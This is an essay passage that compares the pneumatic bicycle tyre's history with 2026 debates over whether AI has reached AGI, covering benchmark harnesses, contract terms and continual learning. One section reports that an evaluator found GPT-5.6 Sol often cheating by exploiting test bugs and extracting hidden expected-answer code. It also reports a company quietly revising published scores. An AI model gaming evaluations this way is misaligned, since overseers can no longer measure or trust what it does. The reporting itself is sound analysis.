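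He also notes that the safety's chain drive came largely from tricycles, on which makers learned to build it reliably. They showed more tricycles than bicycles at the 1883 Stanley Show, 289 models against 233. Lawson had put a chain on his Bicyclette four years earlier, so the Bicyclette may have failed partly because of its looks and partly because of the quality of its chain.

### Thomson's aerial wheels

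The strongest historical evidence that the air tyre's performance did not by itself bring success is that Robert William Thomson, a 23-year-old Scottish engineer, had already patented one in December 1845. Commercial Motor's *Robert Thomson's Great Invention* quotes his description of it as a hollow belt around a carriage wheel that would make the carriage's motion easier and quieter. According to Materials World (2011), he cemented together folds of canvas soaked in rubber solution, treated them with sulphur, put a strong leather casing around the tube, and bolted it all to a wooden wheel.

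In March 1847 Thomson ran two carriages side by side in Regent's Park in London. According to Country Life, the one on his "Aerial Wheels" comfortably outpaced the other, astonishing sceptical onlookers, and passengers in other carriages liked the smoother, quieter ride. One set of tyres ran for 1,200 miles without obvious wear, though a recent article in The Engineer gives that distance as a claim made at the time. The Press and Journal reports that the patent claimed air tyres cut the force needed to draw a vehicle by up to 60 per cent.

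None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial. A carriage's speed depends on the horse and the driver, and the 60 per cent is an inventor's figure for his own product. But the direction of the effect is believable, since London's roads were rough and carriage wheels usually had iron rims. Thomson's tyre, like Dunlop's, reduced both vibration and effort, and onlookers reacted to it much as the Belfast crowd reacted to Hume's, but hardly anybody bought it.

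The usual explanation is a manufacturing problem. Country Life says that the tubes were difficult and expensive to produce, and Bitesized Britain's *Robert Thomson* says that nobody could make rubber thin and strong enough for them. Rubber makers had only just learned to vulcanise rubber by heating it with sulphur so that it stays elastic instead of going sticky or brittle. Thomson went on to develop solid rubber tyres.

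This explanation probably covers most of the case, but the customers were different too. For a carriage owner, rolling resistance meant feeding his horses more hay, and he could already soften his ride with steel springs, so an expensive tyre offered him only a little more comfort. A cyclist in 1889 had to overcome the resistance with his own legs, and his machine was too light to carry much springing. Cheap, thin rubber in 1847 would have lowered the tyre's price, but it would not have given carriage owners as strong a reason to buy as cyclists later had.

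Thomson's patent later invalidated Dunlop's, so Dunlop's company had no monopoly on putting air in a tyre. Tompkins (1982), who had spent more than forty years in Dunlop's technical department, writes in *The development of the tyre* that Thomson's patent came to light two years after Dunlop patented his own idea. Ritchie lists half a dozen firms, including Macintosh and North British Rubber, that competed fiercely in the new market, and they helped to make air tyres plentiful.

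### The parts that made the tyre practical

Dunlop's first tyres were glued and bound to the rim, so a rider with a puncture had to peel off rubber and canvas to reach the tube. According to The Public Domain Review, the American cycling writer Robert Scott called the tyre "one of the grandest ideas in the way of anti-vibration" in 1889 but worried that it would cut and collapse.

By 1891 cyclists could say fairly precisely what tyres still lacked. E. R. Shipton, the secretary of the Cyclists' Touring Club, lectured at the Stanley Show, and Griffin wrote up the lecture for *Cycling*. In that account, a practical tyre had to be simple, cheap, and easy to repair and inflate. It had to leak very little and resist cuts, and the trade had to be able to supply enough of them. The list does not include speed, which comes up separately in a sketch of the ideal racing tyre, with silk in place of canvas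 and the thinnest possible rubber. Griffin remarks that cost did not matter to most racing men.

Detachable tyres met the demand for easy repair. The Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre* credits Thomas Jeffery, an American bicycle maker, with an 1882 patent for a clincher tyre, one whose edges hook under the lips of the rim. It dates the English engineer Charles Welch's detachable tyre to 1890. Welch put a loop of non-stretch wire in each edge of the tyre and shaped the rim to match.

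Most bicycle wheels still use this principle. The wire loop has to be narrower than the outer edge of the rim, or the tyre would blow off. To get the loop over that edge, the rider pushes one side of it down into a channel along the middle of the rim, which gives him slack on the opposite side. The loop will pass if its diameter is at least the average of the diameters of the rim's edge and the channel. If the loop is 600 mm across and the edge 612 mm, the channel needs a diameter of 588 mm or less, so it has to be only 6 mm deeper than the seat on which the wire rests. Once the tube is full of air, it holds both wires against the rim, and the tyre cannot come off. A rider could now mend a puncture at the roadside with his hands or a simple lever.

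The dates fit the idea that better parts opened the general market. Detachable tyres went on sale in the early 1890s, and the air tyre's share of the Stanley Show rose from 14 per cent to 85 per cent between early 1891 and 1893. However, the du Cros company was also opening a factory in Coventry, rival firms were entering the trade, and manufacturers were paying champions to break records on their tyres and advertising the records heavily in the cycling papers. Because all of this happened in about two years, it is impossible to tell from the show figures how much of the rise came from better rims, cheaper tyres or more advertising.

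### Three explanations of the tyre's success

The simplest explanation is that air tyres were physically better. That accounts for why racing cyclists quickly gave up solid tyres and did not go back, and for how quickly riders broke records afterwards. In 1886 G. P. Mills rode from Land's End to John o'Groats on a high-wheeler in five days, one hour and 45 minutes. In 1894 he rode it on a safety bicycle with air tyres in three days, five hours and 49 minutes, over a third less time.

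The tyre contributed less to the records than the record books suggest, though. Mills had changed his whole bicycle, and James Blair, an NCU official, credited the records of 1893 to a better surface at the Herne Hill track and to tandem pacemakers, which shelter the rider behind them from the wind. The tyre's superiority also doesn't explain the forty-year neglect of Thomson's tyre or the cushion tyres of 1891, unless one adds that the tyre was superior only for certain people at a certain price.

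Another explanation is that the air tyre had to wait for complementary parts: strong thin rubber, a light bicycle with a chain, and a way for riders to take the tyre off. This accounts for the gap between Thomson and Dunlop, and fits the delay between the first races and the general market. It doesn't explain the early adopters well. Hume and the du Cros brothers raced on air tyres before detachable ones existed, and the Edlin works built the first batch of twelve air-tyred bicycles when Dunlop's patent was only months old. Someone also had to pay for the missing parts, and tyre makers had little reason to do so until the air tyre, a curiosity since 1847, had made its name in racing.

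Pinch and Bijker's explanation of the air tyre, as a cure for vibration that turned out to be a way of going fast, fits the dates least well. Thomson had promised to reduce the power needed to move a vehicle as early as 1845. Most accounts of Dunlop's invention say that he rolled a wheel with an air tube across his yard beside the solid-tyred wheel from his son's tricycle, and that the air-filled one went much further. If the story is true, he knew that the tyre saved effort before he fitted it to a vehicle, whatever he stressed in his patent. Hume was racing on it ten months after Dunlop applied for that patent, when almost nobody could have bought one, so there was hardly any time for people to settle on seeing the tyre as a cure for vibration before they saw it as a way of going fast.

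The bicycle's history supports a more modest version of the argument. Groups cared about different effects of the tyre and tolerated different numbers of faults. Racing men cared about speed and could put up with punctures, so they bought a tyre that failed most of Shipton's tests, and their money and publicity sustained it until a clerk could use it. This version holds only if the tyre really was faster. Ritchie's position is close to this. He writes that technical change in the bicycle "was not socially neutral", but he also says that the safety bicycle was faster.

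The American single-tube tyre might have been a better example for Pinch and Bijker. Most American bicycles used it from the end of the 1890s to the 1930s. The maker vulcanised the casing and the inner tube into one piece. Riders usually had to glue the tyre to a wooden rim, and it was hard to maintain. Paul Rubenson, a bicycle historian who uses SCOT, points out that it was almost unknown outside the United States. American makers had access to the same rubber as everyone else, and one of them, Jeffery, had patented a detachable design.

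Neither superior performance nor missing parts explains why the United States kept the awkward tyre for forty years, so a historian has to look at who was making, selling and buying American bicycles. Rubenson connects the tyre with the early collapse of cycling as everyday transport there. That collapse may also have helped the tyre survive, since adults who didn't rely on a bicycle to get to work had little reason to demand a tyre they could mend at the roadside.

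## How AI systems come to be described as working

Historians have to work out what people thought of the air tyre from patents, race reports and trade shows, because everyone who argued about it is dead. Disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) are still going on, which is the stage at which Collins preferred to study controversies, and the participants post their opinions online within hours. In September 2026 they argued mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term roughly means a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, but each group defines it differently, and some people use it without defining it.

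### An earlier dispute about neural networks

Sociologists were applying constructivist ideas to AI by the 1990s. In 1996 Mikel Olazaran published *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* in *Social Studies of Science*, the journal in which Pinch and Bijker had set out SCOT. The perceptron was an early neural network, the type of system used in today's large AI models. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt championed the perceptron from the late 1950s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit symbols and rules, and in 1969 they published a book of proofs about what perceptrons could not do.

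The best-known limit can be shown with a simple perceptron that has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose it has to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0, so *t* cannot be negative. When only one input is 1, the total has to exceed *t*, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A network with an extra layer of units does not have this limit, but in 1969 researchers had no widely known way to train one.

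Many researchers came to believe that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book had shown neural networks in general to be a dead end. Olazaran argued that the book's proofs left room for other interpretations, and that this one prevailed because symbolic AI was gaining money and authority. This looks like what Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure, but it did not last. In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and the field revised its account of what the book had shown, although the proofs had not changed. Olazaran explains well why people read so much into the proofs, but neural networks came back largely because backpropagation could do something earlier training methods could not.

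### Who judges, and by what standard

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that needs little human direction and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials did not formally claim that Astra qualified.

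Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI a poorly defined term and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Pinch and Bijker would tell a researcher to split a group whose members disagreed in this way. That may go too far here, since Altman and Brockman seem to disagree more about the term AGI than about the model.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. In March Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Fortune (2026) notes that he did not mention this definition in September. An analyst told the magazine that Astra's ability to build such a company would remain hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

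Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that he said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* gives his estimate that Astra might manage one or two of the ten tasks on a list he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher.

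Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write a definition under which AGI has to match a well-educated adult, and several of his ten tasks go well beyond that. The tasks are indeed harder than the definition requires, since they include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, which hardly any well-educated adults do. But Marcus and Brundage wrote the list for a bet at the end of 2024, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra. Huang set a test in March and dropped it in September, which looks more like moving the goalposts.

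Customers care about more practical things. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, an employee of the trading firm Jane Street says that Astra's code needs less rework before it is ready to use, and the head of Higgsfield AI says that the model completes complex creative jobs with up to 20 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text by which OpenAI charges. OpenAI chose whom to quote, so the praise is no surprise, but none of these customers calls the model AGI.

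Forecasters need a standard they can apply at a future date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, relies on the agreement of its own panel.

| Group | What counts as success | Judgment on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the developer | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Brockman believes that OpenAI has reached AGI; the launch materials do not claim it |
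| Nvidia, the chip maker | In March, creating a billion-dollar company; in September, no stated test | AGI has arrived |
| ARC Prize, a test maker | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Progress, but no claim of AGI |
| Customers whom OpenAI quotes | Less rework, lower cost, better documents | Better than earlier models |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten listed tasks | One or two, on Marcus's estimate |
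| Forecasters | Agreement by most of a panel | None, because the survey came before Astra |

### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize is a foundation that designs tests for AI. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. ARC Prize scores AI models by how few actions they need compared with that baseline.

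To play the games, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the harness that ARC Prize used. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what its staff found when they investigated.

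The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. OpenAI's staff changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

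ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to make comparisons between companies fair and a model's weaknesses easier to see. OpenAI argued that testers should use the settings that its customers use. When Astra came out five weeks later, ARC Prize ran it both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long sessions. ARC Prize tested Astra at every reasoning setting that OpenAI offers users.

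| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no private reasoning than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The model mattered too, since Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness. In the middle column, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than at low effort. Perhaps a model that cannot think privately writes more in its notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize does not explain the result.

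Which score to use depends on the comparison. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago as they play the games, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. In its launch table, OpenAI set Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter beside Sol's 7.8 per cent without it. Both the model and the harness differ, so the table cannot show how much better Astra is. A footnote mentions the harness OpenAI used for Astra, but readers have to work out how it affects the comparison.

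"Human level" also has no settled meaning here. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games, because the score depends on how few actions a player takes. Astra's 62.7 per cent was already above that estimate, although that score came from different games, which ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize bases its claim that Astra beat the human baseline on the adapter results, in which Astra took fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels.

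OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the outside world often lacks. ARC Prize says it had already warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It admitted that it had wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games.

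Marcus interpreted the same results as support for symbolic AI. ARC Prize had noticed that Astra kept its notes in its own compact code, recording objects, rules and planned moves as symbols. In a passage that gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus calls Astra a genuine advance and says that he feels vindicated, having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. The old dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks has not quite ended, because Marcus can point to the symbols and his opponents can reply that a neural network invented them.

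### A persuasive number and a change of test

The 99.9 per cent figure was much like the result that Hill's colleagues cited against Dicke. It came from a respected source and was easy to repeat, and few people who repeated it knew how the testers had produced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage had set 99.9 beside 7.8 without mentioning the harness. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who says that Astra effectively reached human parity on the test, but omits the foundation's statement that it was not claiming AGI.

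However, it failed as rhetorical closure. ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, and Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Within days, journalists were explaining the harness to general readers. Hill's measurement had not received that kind of scrutiny. ARC Prize's table and testing software are both public.

According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement page and found that OpenAI had altered five other figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back again. OpenAI said that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the changes "benchmaxxing", by which they mean repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn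 Chen of Snorkel AI thought such changes were routine just before a launch.

The score on ARC-AGI-3 also changed, from 98.6 per cent in the draft that journalists received to 99.9 in the final version. ARC Prize's table lists both, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort, so it may have switched from the first result to the second. A gain of 1.3 points hardly matters, but a company that can pick the best of six results will tend to report a slightly flattering one.

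Closure by redefinition seems to fit better at first. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the company has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left it out. So when Brockman welcomed the AGI era, his company's best evidence came from mathematics problems, puzzle games and software exploits.

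Race results won sporting cyclists over to the air tyre, but Marcus and Knoop saw the puzzle scores and still declined to call Astra AGI. OpenAI's table does include a test of work, AutomationBench, on which Astra completed 41.4 per cent of workflows, up from 18.1 for Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra's score is hard to describe as outperforming people at most valuable work.

### Cheating, and help from people

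METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It gives a model coding tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to about a day, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

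How METR treats cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three, and gets the right answer to the other four by cheating. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer. If METR excludes those four attempts, the rate is 50 per cent and the horizon is 16 hours, but only six tasks support the estimate.

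| How METR treated cheating | Sol's 50 per cent time horizon | Range of uncertainty (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As no attempt | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks and 11.3 hours as roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the rival company Anthropic. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

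Sol's ability does not depend on the convention for counting cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol would have failed those tasks without cheating, and counting it as success assumes that it would have solved them. METR could test these assumptions by fixing the bugs and rerunning the tasks, though new bugs might turn up. Until someone does this, convention determines which figure goes in a headline. The cheating rate also depends partly on how the testers word their instructions, as METR points out.

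METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Since its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

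People can also make a system look more capable by helping it. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

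Those two statements are consistent, since interns need supervision and OpenAI did not claim otherwise. But METR counts only what a model does without help. If more than half of the successes needed help, fewer than half of all the tasks succeeded without it, even if no task failed. The system would therefore miss METR's 50 per cent mark on tasks of that length. This comparison is rough because the two organisations use different tasks and some of the interventions may have been unnecessary.

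In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins had similarly argued that computers often seem to do a whole job because the people around them fill gaps and correct mistakes, usually without noticing. OpenAI at least counted the interventions. But it built the system, chose the goal, took the measurements and employs the researchers who use the results, so there is no separate group of customers or testers who could disagree.

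### AGI by agreement

Because AGI has no settled definition, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Taken literally, this question applies the constitutive reading to AI, because AGI would arrive when most of the panel agreed that it had.

The institute adopted the rule because forecasters can count votes. It also gave the panel a definition: AGI must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel could therefore get it wrong, much as a jury can send an innocent defendant to prison. If the panel agreed several years late, AGI would have been doing the work all that time.

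OpenAI and Microsoft also once planned to use a panel, with far more money at stake. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI since 2019, and some of its rights were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The terms it announced six months later do not mention AGI (OpenAI, 2026).

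| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
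| Where OpenAI may sell its services | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, for products that developers build on | On any cloud |

Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets the clause on payments as the end of the AGI provision. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing, saying that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler himself thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

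This was the only dispute about AGI to close in 2026, and it fits Pinch and Bijker's idea of redefinition well. The companies had needed to know when AGI existed in order to divide the revenue. They replaced that question with a date, 2030, and a cap, so they didn't have to settle what AGI was or get a ruling from the experts.

Bargaining power probably explains why the companies agreed better than Pinch and Bijker's scheme does. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, whose services it wanted to sell on its own cloud, and Microsoft had hinted it might dispute that deal. Under the new terms, OpenAI could use any cloud, while Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI and gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not end early.

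Brockman made his remark about the AGI era a little over four months after that agreement. The new contract had lowered the legal and financial stakes of such a remark, though the timing does not show that this made him bolder. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether his remark was a formal declaration, and OpenAI would have had good reason to seek one, because its payments to Microsoft depended on the experts' answer.

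## Whether one added capability could make AI work suddenly

OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract, but many people who follow AI still expect a moment when the systems start to work, and they often name the ability that will bring it about. In 2025 and 2026 the usual candidate was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training has finished, as a new employee does on the job.

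The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude cannot learn from use in any lasting way. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs as intended. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion piece from 2026, explains that developers then freeze the weights, so the documents users show the model cannot change them. The model can use information from the current conversation but loses it when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient cannot form new memories.

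### The argument for a missing part

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave the best-known version of the argument in June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting, but the models did not improve after the first day. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and expecting the next to play Charlie Parker from written notes.

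He guessed that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But he thought solving continual learning would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models", because copies of one model could do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned. Later, while interviewing Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he said that this "almost looks like a sort of intelligence explosion", according to *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*.

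The logic is sound if every part is necessary. If a job needs ten abilities and a worker who lacks any one of them is useless, the worker's usefulness can be modeled by scoring each ability 1 if the worker has it and 0 if not, then multiplying the scores. A worker with nine of the abilities scores 0, and gaining the tenth raises the score to 1. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. On this reasoning, a system could improve for years while remaining of little use, until one more addition made it useful.

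But when ten abilities are multiplied together, any of them could be the missing one, and people credit whichever arrives last. Robert Thomson's air tyre of 1845 lacked thin, strong rubber. By 1889 makers had that rubber, and the air tyre looked like the part low bicycles had been missing.

People who think AI is missing something do not always agree on what it is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared Patel's view of continual learning. In an earlier interview with Patel, quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Sutskever had named reliability instead. He compared the models to his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but was still far from reliable. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich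 Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. If he is right, the missing three quarters would be hard to describe as a single capability.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has a list of abilities that AI still lacks. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* criticizes him for expecting researchers to work through the list quickly when he does not seem sure it is complete. An incomplete list is a serious problem for the claim that one added capability could make AI work suddenly, because nobody can know which ability is the last one needed until the system works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* allows for this by predicting a shorter path to AGI only if the new techniques scale up and "no other major obstacle emerges".

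Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Patel's June essay that the abilities are matters of degree. He thought people learn on the job by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models do this worse because they are bad at judging their own work and learn little from each example, though they are improving at both. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. In software engineering, he thought models failed mostly because they were poor at working independently or were confused.

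Patel had partly moved toward this view by December. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he writes that solving continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement". He expects rival companies to soon copy a first, partial version, and models to take another five to ten years to learn as well as people. He also lists abilities that people once thought would be enough for AGI, including general understanding and reasoning. Models acquired them, but most knowledge work still needed people. He expects to say in 2030 that continual learning wasn't enough either, and that models still need other abilities, which he calls "X, Y, and Z".

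He still thought the ability mattered, and called a later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The main idea he gave up was that one company could introduce the complete ability and dominate the market. Even in June he had expected a "broken early version" first.

### Several things that could be called continual learning

If continual learning arrived in stages, people would have to decide which stage counted as continual learning. Developers could add at least four different things under that name.

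| Addition | How it would work | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes | The model summarises each session and reads the summary in the next | A summary leaves out much of what the model had learned |
| A longer memory for text | The model rereads everything from earlier sessions | It suits work that consists mostly of text |
| Frequent retraining | The developer updates the weights every week, and later every day, with data from real work | Each update has to preserve what the model already knew |
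| Learning as people do | The model picks up a skill from a few examples and keeps it | In 2025 Patel saw no obvious way to build it into current models |

Patel had tried the first. After the programming tool Claude Code condensed a long session into a summary, it often undid improvements that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them. Longer memory might avoid this. At 30,000 tokens of text a day, 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work, more than most people need to learn a job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, described frequent retraining in his own reply to Patel. In his scenario, a more elegant version replaces a clumsy one within months.

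Researchers have demonstrated something like frequent retraining on a small scale. Mint describes a June 2025 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. A small model that could not solve any of the puzzles in a test set then solved over 70 per cent. This is the kind of jump we would expect if the missing-capability claim were true. Astra made a similar jump on the games of ARC-AGI-3, scoring far higher when the harness preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next. Both jumps were on puzzles or games, though, where no manager changes her mind about what she wants.

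A customer whose assistant remembers her preferences from a file of notes might reasonably say that continual learning has arrived. Patel would probably say it had not, and an engineer might ask whether the weights had changed. Pinch and Bijker would recognise the situation, because the groups could look at the same product and disagree about whether it has the missing capability.

### Dating the change

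The bicycle's history suggests that groups will give different dates for when AI began to work, depending on the test they use. It also suggests that later writers will settle on one date, as they settled on 1884 for the safety bicycle, although it took nineteen years to stabilise.

People already give different dates. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention that the economist Tyler Cowen had judged o3, a model OpenAI released that spring, to be AGI. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI starts to transform the world faster than people can foresee. Hassabis had said that humanity was only in its "foothills".

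| Who | What they expect or have recognised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | AGI | Spring 2025 |
| Sam Altman | The singularity | Under way by July 2026 |
| Jensen Huang | AGI | September 2026 |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | A satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Flexible learning on the job | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | Learning any white-collar job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 |

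This spread supports the bicycle argument less than it seems to, because the people in the table give dates for different things. Kokotajlo and Patel come closest to dating the same thing, and they disagree about causes, which events could settle, rather than about what continual learning means. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to speed up AI research by 2028, so that advances that would otherwise have taken until 2032 arrive within the year.

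People also disagree about the dates of changes that really were sudden, so the spread of dates would be more informative if someone compared it with what each view predicts. If one addition turned failure into success, groups with different needs should notice within a few months of one another. If AI follows the pattern of the air tyre, the dates should be years apart. Racing men in Dublin had switched to air tyres about a year after the first recorded race on them, but most makers at the 1891 Stanley Show were still offering other kinds of tyre.

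Evidence that the date depends on the test is easier to find. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using a rival model for most of his work. Whether someone dates progress to that release could therefore depend on whether they test for intelligence or usefulness.

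The prediction that one moment will stand out in hindsight can't be tested yet, but there is a precedent. Patel compares continual learning with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the conversation. People tend to credit this ability to GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in the 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Yet developers have improved in-context learning ever since, for example by letting models take in far more text. If a company puts "continual learning" in the title of a paper, historians may well date that ability to the paper too.

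They may also have trouble finding out when it happened. *Continual learning achieved*, a forum discussion, began with a rumour that a company had already done it. One reader guessed that the companies had made some progress but not solved the problem. Another asked whether a company would release such a model at all, or might use it privately while selling weaker ones. A laboratory could use a better model for months before outsiders saw it, whereas a new bicycle could be seen by anyone once it was on the road.

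### Whether AGI could be a milestone

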